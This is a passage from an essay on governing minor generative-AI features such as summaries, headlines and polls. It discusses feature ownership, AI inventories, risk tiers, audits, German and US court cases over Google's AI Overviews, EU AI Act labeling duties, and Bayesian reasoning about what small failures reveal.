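Switching a feature off also doesn't fix the artifacts people have already seen. The company can delete stored copies, as Spotify did with its faulty listening reports, and clear cached text that would otherwise reappear. But deleting a false summary doesn't correct the beliefs of people who have read it. This hardly matters for a clumsy product title. If a summary attributed a positive medical test to the wrong person, though, the company should tell the reader what was wrong and show the original message. To do that, it needs a record of who received which text, and for summaries generated on a phone, that record may exist only on the phone.

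## Who is responsible inside the organization

Somebody needs the authority to switch off a faulty feature, correct its errors and tell readers about them. An owner is a named person or team that monitors a feature, receives complaints about it and can switch it off. A feature can have no owner even if many people work on it.

### How a feature ends up without an owner

Suppose a marketplace app adds one-line summaries to its sellers' listings. At least seven groups might have a hand in them.

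| Group | What it does | What it might assume |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Supplies and updates the model | Customers test the model for their own uses |
| Platform team | Connects the model to the app | The product team checks the text |
| Product team | Writes the prompt and launches the feature | An alarm will go off if quality drops |
| Growth or search team | Reuses the summaries as page titles for search engines | The product team has already checked them |
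| Trust and safety | Removes abuse and scams | A polite but false summary is the product team's problem |
| Legal | Approves the terms and the AI label | The feature still works as it did at launch |
| Support | Answers complaints | Engineers read its weekly report |

The example is invented, and at a small company one person might do several of these jobs. Each assumption is understandable. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's point that decisions that are each right in their own context can still combine to cause a failure.

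Suppose the provider updates the model, and some summaries turn "not waterproof" into "waterproof". The product team has moved on to its next launch. The platform team's dashboard shows that the model is returning text on time. Buyers complain to support, whose staff can issue refunds but can't change the prompt. Each team is doing its job, but none is assigned to check the summaries.

Companies rarely publish enough to show where a gap in responsibility occurred, though Anthropic's account of its three bugs in 2025 is an exception. The Guardian had asked Microsoft not to use experimental generative AI on its journalism before the poll about Lilie James appeared, so somebody at Microsoft presumably knew of the request. It isn't public whether the request reached the people running the polls.

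The search team's page titles create a further problem if the product team doesn't know about them. If the product team rewrites its prompt to make the summaries chattier, the page titles change too, and the product team has no reason to check them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper from Google by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, calls systems that silently rely on another model's output "undeclared consumers". The paper recommends access restrictions, because engineers on a deadline will use whatever data is most convenient. If the search team has to request access, the product team at least learns that the search team is using the summaries.

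### Google Discover's change of status

Google's public statements about its Discover headlines show how hard it is for outsiders to tell who approved a feature and what they approved it as. In early December 2025, Google called the headlines a "small UI [user interface] experiment", according to Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025). TechDator quotes a longer extract from the statement, in which Google said it was testing a design that "changes the placement of existing headlines".

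By late January 2026, Google was describing a Discover feature it had "launched" the previous year. In the full statement, given in 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*, Google said each overview's headline drew on a range of sites and was "not a rewrite of an individual article headline".

Writing a headline from several articles creates new text, whereas moving an existing headline only changes the layout. A reviewer who read only the December description would have had little reason to check accuracy, but outsiders don't know how Google's staff described the test to one another. The two statements may also refer to different things. 9to5Google had reported a test of AI summaries in mid-2025, and the test expanded to headlines later that year, so the "feature" could be the whole topic overview. Outsiders therefore can't tell when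 the headlines stopped being an experiment, or whether anyone made a separate decision about them.

On February 5, about two weeks after confirming the feature, Google (2026) updated the systems that choose articles for Discover, partly to reduce "sensational content and clickbait". During the test, The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* had pointed out that the generated headlines broke Google's rules against clickbait. The team working to reduce clickbait may be separate from the team whose model produced it, but Google hasn't said how it divides this work.

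In March 2026 Google was also testing AI-generated headlines in ordinary search results. Its spokespeople told The Verge that the test was "not yet approved for a fuller launch", according to an extract in Briefly's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines*. A fuller launch therefore seems to need an approval that a test doesn't. Google hasn't published what either stage involves, and it may have checked accuracy carefully at both. The only result it has publicly cited for the Discover headlines is user satisfaction.

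### When review should begin

A company can run an experiment without the reviews it requires for a launch, such as testing accuracy, checking for legal problems or naming an owner. This is sensible for most experiments. Trying a different button color on 1% of users does little harm and is easy to undo. Google runs tens of thousands of live experiments a year, CJR reported. If the number were 20,000 and each needed a 40-hour review, the reviews would take about 400 people working full time for a year.

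A false artifact harms its reader just as much whether or not the company calls the feature an experiment. A test on a small share of users can still produce many false artifacts. If the company behind the example feature tested it on 1% of users for 60 days, it would produce 6 million artifacts, of which about 6,000 would be wrong and six gravely wrong. Google wouldn't tell The Verge how small its search test was.

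It makes more sense to choose which experiments to review by what they do. If 1% of those 20,000 experiments showed the public newly generated text, reviewing them would take 8,000 hours, the work of four people. The review could also be split in two. Before the first outside user sees any text, someone would record who owns the test, what the worst plausible artifact would be and how to stop the test. The full review would have to be finished before the test reaches, say, 30 days or a million artifacts, whichever comes first. The 1% test of the example feature would reach a million artifacts on its tenth day.

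Without such a limit, an experiment can become a permanent product because nobody ends it. Similarly, Sculley and colleagues warn that teams short of time may put prototypes into full use.

### Gaps between organizations

Readers may blame someone who doesn't work for the company that produced the text. Discover's cards show the logos of up to three news outlets and a picture from the first one, according to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026). Tapping the picture opens that outlet's article. A careful reader could notice that the card lacks the "Follow" button found on a single publisher's card, but most readers probably don't, so the outlet gets the blame for a headline it neither wrote nor approved.

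Publishers also have little bargaining power. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their Google traffic rose from 37% to roughly 68%. It also found nothing in Google's documentation for ordinary search results that would let publishers opt out of title rewrites.

An app developer that uses another company's model is responsible for the text its app produces but can't inspect the model, and the model's provider doesn't know the app. Sculley and colleagues warn that even an improvement to an input can harm a system that has adapted to the old version. They recommend keeping a frozen copy of the old version until someone has checked the new one, although the copy may become outdated and maintaining several versions costs money. A developer can do this only if the provider offers fixed versions.

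Sometimes a customer doesn't know that it has bought AI. The US Internal Revenue Service used a contractor, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, and its officials said they were unaware that the service involved AI, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Australia, the Audit Office of New South Wales's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined AI at ten of the state's largest agencies and found that only one had considered the particular risks of AI in its purchasing. Vendors also add AI to software that their customers already use, so a feature can appear without a purchase or a launch. A contract can at least require the vendor to disclose its use of AI and announce changes.

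### An inventory of AI features

A company has to know which AI features it has before it can assign owners to them. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems, defining roles clearly, and planning how to retire systems safely. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers responsibilities and impact assessments, and outside auditors can certify that an organization meets it. Neither document specifies whether a caption feature needs its own inventory entry.

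The best public evidence on how complete AI inventories are comes from governments, whose auditors publish their findings. The IRS inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. A tool for spotting possible insider threats took more than two and a half years to be listed. Several contracted tools that help build criminal cases were missing, partly because the officials responsible didn't realize the rules applied to them.

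The IRS had also suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff, and it accepted entries that listed only a name, contacts and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. That seems right for a minor feature, because the contact is the most useful part of the entry when something goes wrong.

Other governments have similar gaps. All ten New South Wales agencies examined for AI keep a register, but four list only the AI that has gone through the state's assessment process, so their registers omit any system that skipped it. New York City has no complete inventory and relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). News From The States found that the New York State Police was absent from the state's inventory despite reports of its heavy investment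 in AI. The federal Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, MeriTalk reported, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses.

These audits looked at whole systems, many of them more conspicuous than a caption or poll. Companies might do better, since their model use shows up on their bills, or worse, since few outsiders check.

An inventory needs a rule about what counts as one entry. The IRS built a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to look for noncompliance. The IRS counted this as one use because the goals were similar, but GAO thought each setting had its own risks and needed its own entry. GAO's approach suits generative features better. If the marketplace app wrongly describes an item as "waterproof", a buyer on the listing page can still read the seller's full description, but someone looking at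 search results may see only that word.

The company's record of AI features and their owners needs a source other than self-reporting. A company could refuse to issue the access key that software needs to call a model until someone has entered the feature's name, its owner and the location of its off switch. This wouldn't catch a team that copies stored text instead of calling a model, so access to that text needs controls as well.

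### Risk tiers that count volume

Banks have sorted their models by risk for years. In April 2026 three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, says they plan to ask for information on how banks use generative AI. Product companies can also sort their models by risk, but for now the guidance gives them no rule to follow.

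Under the guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure exposure numerically, for example by the size of a loan portfolio. For an immaterial model, the bank may need only to list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

The regulators define model risk by its financial consequences, so a company that copied their definition exactly would probably rank its captions as immaterial. The company would have to expand the definition to include harm to users and to the people its artifacts describe.

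It would also have to account for volume. Suppose a clinic's software writes 1,000 patient letters a day and 1 in 10,000 is gravely wrong, which works out to one grave error every ten days. An artifact from the example feature is 100 times less likely to be gravely wrong, but the feature produces so many that it makes ten grave errors a day, 100 times as many as the clinic's software. Reviewers who considered only the risk of a single artifact would put all their effort into the letters.

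A company usually doesn't know a feature's error rate before launch, so it could assign the feature to a tier based on its expected volume and the worst output it could plausibly produce. The cutoffs below are arbitrary. Every feature gets an inventory entry and an owner, and the table lists what else it needs.

| Worst plausible artifact | Under 10,000 a day | 10,000 to 1 million a day | Over 1 million a day |
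|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy text | Nothing more | Nothing more | Quarterly sample |
| False claim about a product or article | Quarterly sample | Monthly sample | Daily sample |
| False claim about a person's health, crimes or death | Tests by subject before launch | Tests by subject and a daily sample | Tests, a daily sample and a senior manager's approval |

The worst plausible artifact is easy to underestimate. Raji and colleagues review a hypothetical photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. They show that the booth could exclude some autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common, even though the worst outcome seems to be a dissatisfied customer.

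Assigning a risk tier to each feature separately can also hide the total risk. If a company has 200 minor features and each has a 1% chance of a serious public failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, assuming the features fail independently. If they all use the same model, one bad update could affect many of them at once, which is why the Federal Reserve recommends assessing risk across models as well as for each one.

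### Internal audits

Raji and colleagues propose that a dedicated team of employees audit an AI system in five stages before it launches. For the marketplace summaries, the auditors would first establish what the summaries are for and whom a false one could hurt. Second, they would list everyone who works on the feature, what each person contributes, and how the feature could fail. Third, they would collect the existing documents on the model and its data. Fourth, they would test for the most likely and most harmful failures, such as a summary that drops the word "not". Finally, they would agree on repairs with the product team or recommend against the launch.

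The list of people is particularly useful here because it would show that nobody was responsible for checking summaries after launch. The list would include the search team only if the auditors asked who else uses the text.

Raji and colleagues call auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", though they allow for a lighter version. They leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit, and a minor feature is likely to drop out at exactly this point. The tiers above are one way to choose. (Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, but that doesn't show whether Google audited its Discover headlines this way.)

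Internal auditors also share an interest with the company they audit, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. The Federal Reserve says reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. A junior employee who reports to the head of the product team may have the expertise but lacks the independence and standing.

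### Expiry dates and complaint deadlines

A review before launch can't cover later changes or features that are already running. In New South Wales, 2 of the 15 AI projects that auditors selected had not been assessed under the state's framework because they predated it.

An expiry date deals with both problems. The feature switches off after, say, 12 months unless its owner renews it by supplying a recent error rate, a summary of complaints and a list of other systems that use the text. Sculley and colleagues recommend similar periodic reviews for old experimental code, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. A forgotten caption feature won't lose that much money, but it can keep publishing for years after everyone who understood it has left.

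This remedy requires a working off switch and a manager willing to refuse a renewal. Automatic shutdown is also wrong for some features. Blind users shouldn't lose their image descriptions because the review of an alt-text feature is overdue, so that case should go to a senior manager instead.

A complaint route needs a form that records the exact output, a direct path to the feature's owner, and deadlines. For example, the owner might have two working days to answer an ordinary complaint, and four hours to switch off the feature or exclude the subject after a credible report of a serious error. The form should be open to people who don't use the product, such as a publisher or a person named in a summary. Improving the complaint route takes little work, but it won't catch most errors because users never report them.

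Even when the law requires a complaint process, a working one can take time to set up, as New York City shows. State auditors found that the city had no formal process for public concerns about AI. City law required a new office by June 2026, and the office's duties include creating a complaint process. City & State reported that by late August the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further.

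### Whether ownership is worth its cost

Critics can reasonably object that giving every minor feature a formal owner isn't worth the effort. Most captions and polls never hurt anyone, and forms and meetings take time from people who could be improving the product. Named owners may also do no actual oversight. The IRS had inventory rules, a checklist and a governance team, but still had to suspend its quality reviews when staff left.

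Some invented figures show where the objection holds. Suppose a serious public failure takes 2,000 hours of staff time to deal with, and each minor feature has a 1% chance of causing one in a year. The expected loss is 20 hours per feature each year. A 200-hour annual review would take ten times as much staff time as it could save. But naming an owner, testing the off switch and renewing the inventory entry might take two hours, which is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than a tenth. For 200 features, this work would take 400 hours a year, or about a fifth of one person's time.

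If a feature is ten times as likely to fail and each failure takes up ten times as many hours, the expected loss is 2,000 hours a year. The 200-hour review would save more time than it takes if it prevented just over a tenth of that loss. The objection is therefore a good argument for varying the review from feature to feature, but a weak one against giving every feature an owner. These figures also include only the company's own time, not the harm to readers, publishers and people like Lilie James's family.

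There is little public evidence on how many failures an owner prevents. Authority alone isn't enough to prevent them. OpenAI had people who could have stopped its sycophantic update, but they released it despite their testers' doubts. An owner probably helps most reliably by speeding up the response to a failure, because nobody has to spend the first day finding out who can switch the feature off. If no team will spend two hours a year on a feature, the company can retire it.

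## How courts and regulators assign responsibility

Naming an owner settles who inside a company deals with a faulty output, but not whether the company is legally responsible for it. That question is still open in Germany and the United States, where several recent cases concern Google's AI Overviews. Nobody reads these overviews before they appear, and the same is true of captions and polls, so the same arguments could apply to smaller features.

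### The Munich injunction

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", a term Google's autocomplete suggests. The AI Overview first stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It then listed signs of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do. Six days later, a similar search produced a different text, which added the claim that the publisher billed people for services after phone calls that had never happened.

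The model had apparently confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with other companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

On February 2 the publishers' lawyers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

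On May 28 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, on pain of a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). The publishers lost on two minor points. One was the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. The judges didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it.

German law treats a search engine that lists other people's pages as only indirectly responsible for their content, so it must act once it learns of an obvious violation. But the Munich court held Google directly responsible for the overview, because it answered the question in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained, and because only Google controlled the algorithms behind it. Direct responsibility doesn't require proof of fault. The court also thought Google could check an overview by comparing it with the pages it drew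 on. A judge model with access to the source text makes much the same comparison.

Earlier rulings had protected search engines partly because the internet would be hard to use without them. The judges saw no such need for overviews, since people can still use the ordinary links. Most generated captions, polls and headlines would be even easier to give up.

Google argued that the links showed readers where the information came from, and that people knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. Nothing in the overview suggested that it might be unreliable, and the feature would lose much of its value if readers had to check every link. The comparison fits AI-generated headlines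 even better, although a false headline is unlawful only if it violates somebody's rights.

It is less clear how the judges would have ruled without a complaint. They considered whether a duty to check might begin only once someone complains, but didn't have to decide, because Google had received two complaints and still hadn't compared the text with its sources. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because the publishers would then have had nobody to sue over less obvious ones, since the linked websites hadn't made the claims. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than the question of whose text it was.

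The later, corrected overview didn't prevent the injunction against Google, because the model could produce the accusations again and Google hadn't signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if that happened.

Google told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't help a publisher whose overview is wrong. Google later called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it planned to appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). The injunction is preliminary, so a higher court may still rule differently.

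### The Berlin ruling

Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court rejected a claim about the same feature (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume distributor had objected to the answers Google's overviews and its chat-like AI Mode gave when people asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes. The answers named the brands and linked to shops selling cheaper imitations.

The judges had to decide whether Google had "used" the trademarks. Under EU law, that requires active conduct and control over the use, as part of a company's own commercial communication. The judges found that users would recognize the overviews as a new format for search results. In their view, the content depended on what other websites had published, and Google had no decisive influence over it.

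*KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the two rulings and concludes that they don't necessarily contradict each other. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and the overviews largely matched their sources. The perfume distributor had also made clear it wasn't accusing Google of ignoring a complaint.

The two courts disagree about control, however. The Munich judges thought that only Google could influence its algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought that Google didn't steer the result. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* criticizes the Berlin view because the provider chooses the model, its settings and the structure of the answers. That is a fair description of how the product works, but trademark law may require a more specific choice, such as choosing to mention a particular perfume.

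Several other German rulings are closer to Munich's. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons in 2025 because the overview wasn't false in context, but the judges thought Google could be liable for a false one. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* adds a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm ruling based on unfair-competition law. He sees the courts converging, though his list leaves out Berlin. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would carry more weight than any of these rulings.

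### Wolf River Electric and the question of fault

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued Wolf River.

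Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Its complaint alleges that none of the sources Google cited contained the claim, and that one customer canceled a $150,000 contract despite the chief executive's assurances. Wolf River estimated that it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. A court would have to decide how many of the lost sales were due to the overviews.

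Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

The publishers in Munich wanted an order to stop the claims and didn't have to prove fault, but an American plaintiff seeking damages for defamation generally has to. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private plaintiff usually has to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, Wolf River's case is stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and seems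 to have evidence of real losses.

Actual malice is hard to prove when no person read the statement before it appeared. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia case, the plaintiff argued that OpenAI knew its chatbot could make things up. The judge wanted evidence that someone at the company could have known this particular answer would probably be false. By that reasoning, a company could measure its error rate precisely and still not be treated as knowing that any given output was false.

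A complaint can affect whether a company is held responsible for its AI's output. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, is suing Google over 22 statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault. He says he sent Google's legal department letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements date from August 14 or later. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. Starbuck will eventually have to prove malice by the individuals responsible for the publication, not just by the company. The bar at this stage was low, and it was enough that those people might have received the letters and done nothing. Adams also accepted, for now, an AI-generated statement from Google's system that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users.

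The rule on individuals gives companies a reason not to name owners for artifacts. An owner who receives complaints can learn that an artifact is false, so a company without owners might find it easier to deny knowledge. However, ignoring complaints could still count as recklessness, and a working complaint process would probably be evidence of care in a negligence case.

Disclaimers have helped defendants more in the United States than they did in Munich, and were part of the reason OpenAI won the Georgia case. In January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking overviews as fact, according to Mealey's (2026), in *Google*. Adams left the disclaimer question for later because the court had no evidence of what users had seen.

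### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, covers labeling rather than accuracy. Two of its duties matter for unreviewed text. Companies that supply text generators must mark the output in a form software can detect. Companies that use AI to publish text informing the public on "matters of public interest" must disclose that the text is artificial. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in 2025, included extra time for existing systems to meet the marking duty but not the disclosure duty.

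The disclosure duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The table shows how the duty might apply to some of the features described earlier, based on the wording of the law, not on court decisions.

| Artifact | Does the company have to disclose? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Discover headline about a drone ban | Probably | Google could say that it only displays news |
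| Apple's summary of a BBC alert | Doubtful | The phone writes it for one person, and the duty doesn't cover private use |
| Poll beside a news article | Doubtful | A poll asks the public something instead of informing it |
| Alt text on a news photo | Possibly | It depends on what the picture shows |
| Product description or song note | Usually not | Few are about matters of public interest, though a safety claim might be |

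A sampling audit probably doesn't count as human review. The exemption concerns the published text itself, and a daily sample of 4,000 would leave 99.96% of the example feature's artifacts unread. A company could argue that "editorial control" includes supervising the whole process through written rules, filters and samples. That reading is possible, but it would let a company drop the label from millions of texts that no person had seen, which seems contrary to the exemption's purpose.

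Claiming the exemption could also hurt a company's defense in court, because the company would have to say that it holds editorial responsibility for the text. Google, by contrast, argued in Munich that it took no responsibility for the content of its overviews.

Most companies will probably just add a label, since that takes far less work than having people read the output. A label like the one on Apple's news alerts can show readers whom to blame for an error, but it doesn't correct the error.

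The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on labeling AI-generated content. Grünecker argues that the code supports the Berlin court's approach because it focuses on transparency and managing risks, and doesn't treat AI providers as having written everything their models generate. This is weak support, since a labeling code doesn't need to cover liability for false accusations. The Munich judges held that the AI Act adds a right to complain to a regulator without replacing existing remedies.

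### Which errors lead to lawsuits

Lawsuits work best against false statements about an identifiable person or company that notices the error, can prove harm and can afford a lawyer. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes an illustrator whose name appeared beside a newspaper article on the 1970 disappearance of a three-year-old girl. Google's AI summary named the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google corrected this quickly, but defamation law exists for this sort of error.

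Few errors reach court. In early 2026, Reason's *Large Libel Models* counted two new cases as the eighth and ninth AI libel claims in US courts. Even the lowest estimate given earlier for AI Overviews was more than a million wrong answers an hour. Most of those answers defame nobody, but some victims probably never learn what a model has written about them. Wolf River found out only because customers explained why they were leaving.

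If each of the example feature's 10,000 daily errors wastes ten cents' worth of a reader's time, the total loss is $365,000 a year, but no reader loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A stereotyped summary is even less likely to lead to a lawsuit, because the bias may be visible only across hundreds of summaries. A defamation claim over Microsoft's poll about Lilie James would probably fail, because the poll made no false statement and common-law defamation doesn't protect the dead.

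Regulators could deal with small harms spread over many people, because they don't need one victim with a large loss. But Article 50 gives them little basis for doing so, since a company can comply fully by labeling its text, even if the text is often wrong.

### Would liability make these features uneconomic?

At the Munich hearing, Google argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the judges noted that it had offered nothing to support this. A more plausible concern is that companies would become too cautious. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects AI search services to stop naming businesses that they might confuse with others. These services might also withhold accurate warnings about scams.

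Whether a feature earns enough to cover its liability depends on how often its errors lead to claims. The example feature makes 3,650 grave errors a year. If one in 100 leads to a claim costing $100,000, the company pays about $3.65 million a year, or $1 for every 1,000 artifacts. Headlines that bring in advertising might earn more than that, but automatic photo captions might not. A single award of $24.7 million, Wolf River's figure for 2024, would add nearly $7 per 1,000 artifacts in the year the company paid it.

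The company could cut this cost without closing the feature. In the earlier example, a keyword rule marked 1% of artifacts as sensitive, and these contained 8 of the 10 daily grave errors. Leaving out the marked artifacts would cut the expected cost from $1 to about 20 cents per 1,000 artifacts, if all grave errors were equally likely to lead to a claim. On these assumptions, liability would make only the riskiest 1% of the output uneconomic. This option is worse for a search engine, because that 1% may include the answers people most need.

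Liability that begins only with a complaint would burden companies even less. An employee might need only a few minutes to compare one disputed output with its sources, and the company could withhold similar text about that person or business until the check was finished. This seems a reasonable minimum even for a small company. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) shows why the check has to continue after the first correction. James Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, alleges that overviews still contained false claims about him in late September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong. A federal judge had let part of his case proceed that month, but Keene hasn't yet proved the allegations.

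## Whether small failures predict wider governance weaknesses

After a company's software publishes a tasteless poll or a false accusation, customers and regulators may wonder how carefully the company runs its more important AI systems, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions or a model that screens loan applications. The failure could reflect a governance weakness, meaning a lasting defect in how an organization approves, monitors and corrects its AI systems. It could also be an isolated mistake in a feature that nobody thought needed much attention.

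The predictive claim is that a rare failure in a minor feature is evidence that the same company also mishandles its important systems. It can be true even if a company's caption tool and medical chatbot fail for different reasons, and it doesn't imply that fixing the captions would make the chatbot safer.

Small failures may predict wider governance weaknesses because a company's features have a lot in common. If the release form has no question about the worst plausible output, that gap affects the company's chatbot as well as its minor features. The same managers may approve both and earn bonuses for launching on time, and complaints about both may go to the same support desk.

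The argument against treating small failures as a sign of wider weaknesses is that companies sensibly focus their scrutiny where the stakes are high. A company with ten reviewers should probably assign most of them to its loan model, even though its captions will be worse as a result. Gillette, Jayaraman and Zimmerman (2017) make a similar argument about bookkeeping in *Accounting Restatements*, and call it "optimal incompetence". Accountants cost money, so a small company may do best to hire fewer of them and accept more mistakes.

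Which argument applies depends on where the fault arose. A badly worded prompt in a poll generator is weak evidence of problems with the loan model. If the poll generator was allowed to launch without an owner, that is better evidence, provided the loan model went through the same release process.

### What one grave error proves

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds:

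odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence at a weak company / chance of the evidence at a sound company)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence changes nothing.

Suppose one company in five has weak governance. Sound and weak companies both run the example feature, but one artifact in a million is gravely wrong at a sound company and ten in a million at a weak one. The sound company therefore averages 10 grave errors a day and the weak one 100. The chance of at least one on a given day is 99.995% at the sound company and practically 100% at the weak one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.00005. Learning that a grave error occurred that day raises the probability that the company is weak from 20% to 20.0007%.

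The same discovery means much more if the feature is small.

| Artifacts produced | Chance of a grave error at a sound company | Chance at a weak company | Probability that the company is weak, given at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 62% |
| 1 million | 63% | 99.995% | 28% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | Almost 100% | 20% |

How the error came to light also matters. If reviewers check 4,000 random artifacts a day for 30 days, they have an 11% chance of finding at least one grave error at the sound company and a 70% chance at the weak one. Finding one raises the probability of weakness from 20% to 61%, and finding none lowers it to 8%. A social media screenshot of the same false summary is far weaker evidence, because it shows the worst example that millions of users have come across.

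These figures assume that a weak company is weak everywhere, which is the point in dispute. Suppose instead that 80% of companies that mishandle their important systems also neglect their minor features, as do 40% of companies that run their important systems well. Then even proof that a company neglects its captions has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and raises the probability that it mishandles its important systems from 20% to 33%. If the two percentages were equal, neglected captions would not change this probability.

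### Better evidence than a single failure

A feature's error rate is more informative than any single error, but usually only the company can measure it, so outsiders must rely mostly on how the company responds after an error. That response may also be better evidence about the company as a whole, because alarms, complaint desks and incident procedures often serve many products.

The time a company takes to notice a fault is useful evidence if the comparison is fair. Counting days from the start of the fault can mislead, because a fault in 1% of traffic is harder to notice than one that affects everybody. Counting from the first credible complaint is fairer. In the Munich case, Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources after two complaints. If Google handles other complaints the same way, the problem extends beyond one publisher.

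A fault that recurs after a fix is strong evidence of wider governance weaknesses only if it returns at close to its old rate, or if the company never checked whether the fix had worked. Because the example feature produces so many outputs, a fix that removes 90% of its grave errors still leaves one a day, so a persistent journalist will find another.

A good response to a small failure explains the cause, estimates how many people received faulty text and checks whether other products have the same fault. The last step is the most informative about wider governance because it directly addresses whether problems in minor systems extend to important ones. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of having weak governance. If 60% of sound companies and 15% of weak ones would check their other products, learning that the company did so lowers that chance to about 6%.

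Records from before a failure can help show whether the company knowingly accepted the risk or overlooked it. A dated inventory entry that names the feature's owner, describes the worst output it could plausibly produce and records a tested off switch suggests that the company took a calculated risk. If nobody can find out who approved the feature, the same may be true of other features.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence can overstate the probability of weakness if the pieces share a cause. Slow detection, a repeated fault and a poor reply, each with a ratio of 4, would together raise that probability from 20% to 94%. But one understaffed team could be behind all three, in which case they are little more than one piece of evidence and the probability is closer to 50%.

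All these likelihoods are invented. Other industries have studied for decades whether minor failures predict serious ones, and their results give some idea of how large the real ratios might be.

### Minor injuries and deaths at work

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, proposed that behind every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody, a ratio usually drawn as a triangle. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) separate two ideas in his theory. The first is that less severe incidents are more numerous and precede severe ones, and the second is that both have similar causes, so preventing one prevents the other.

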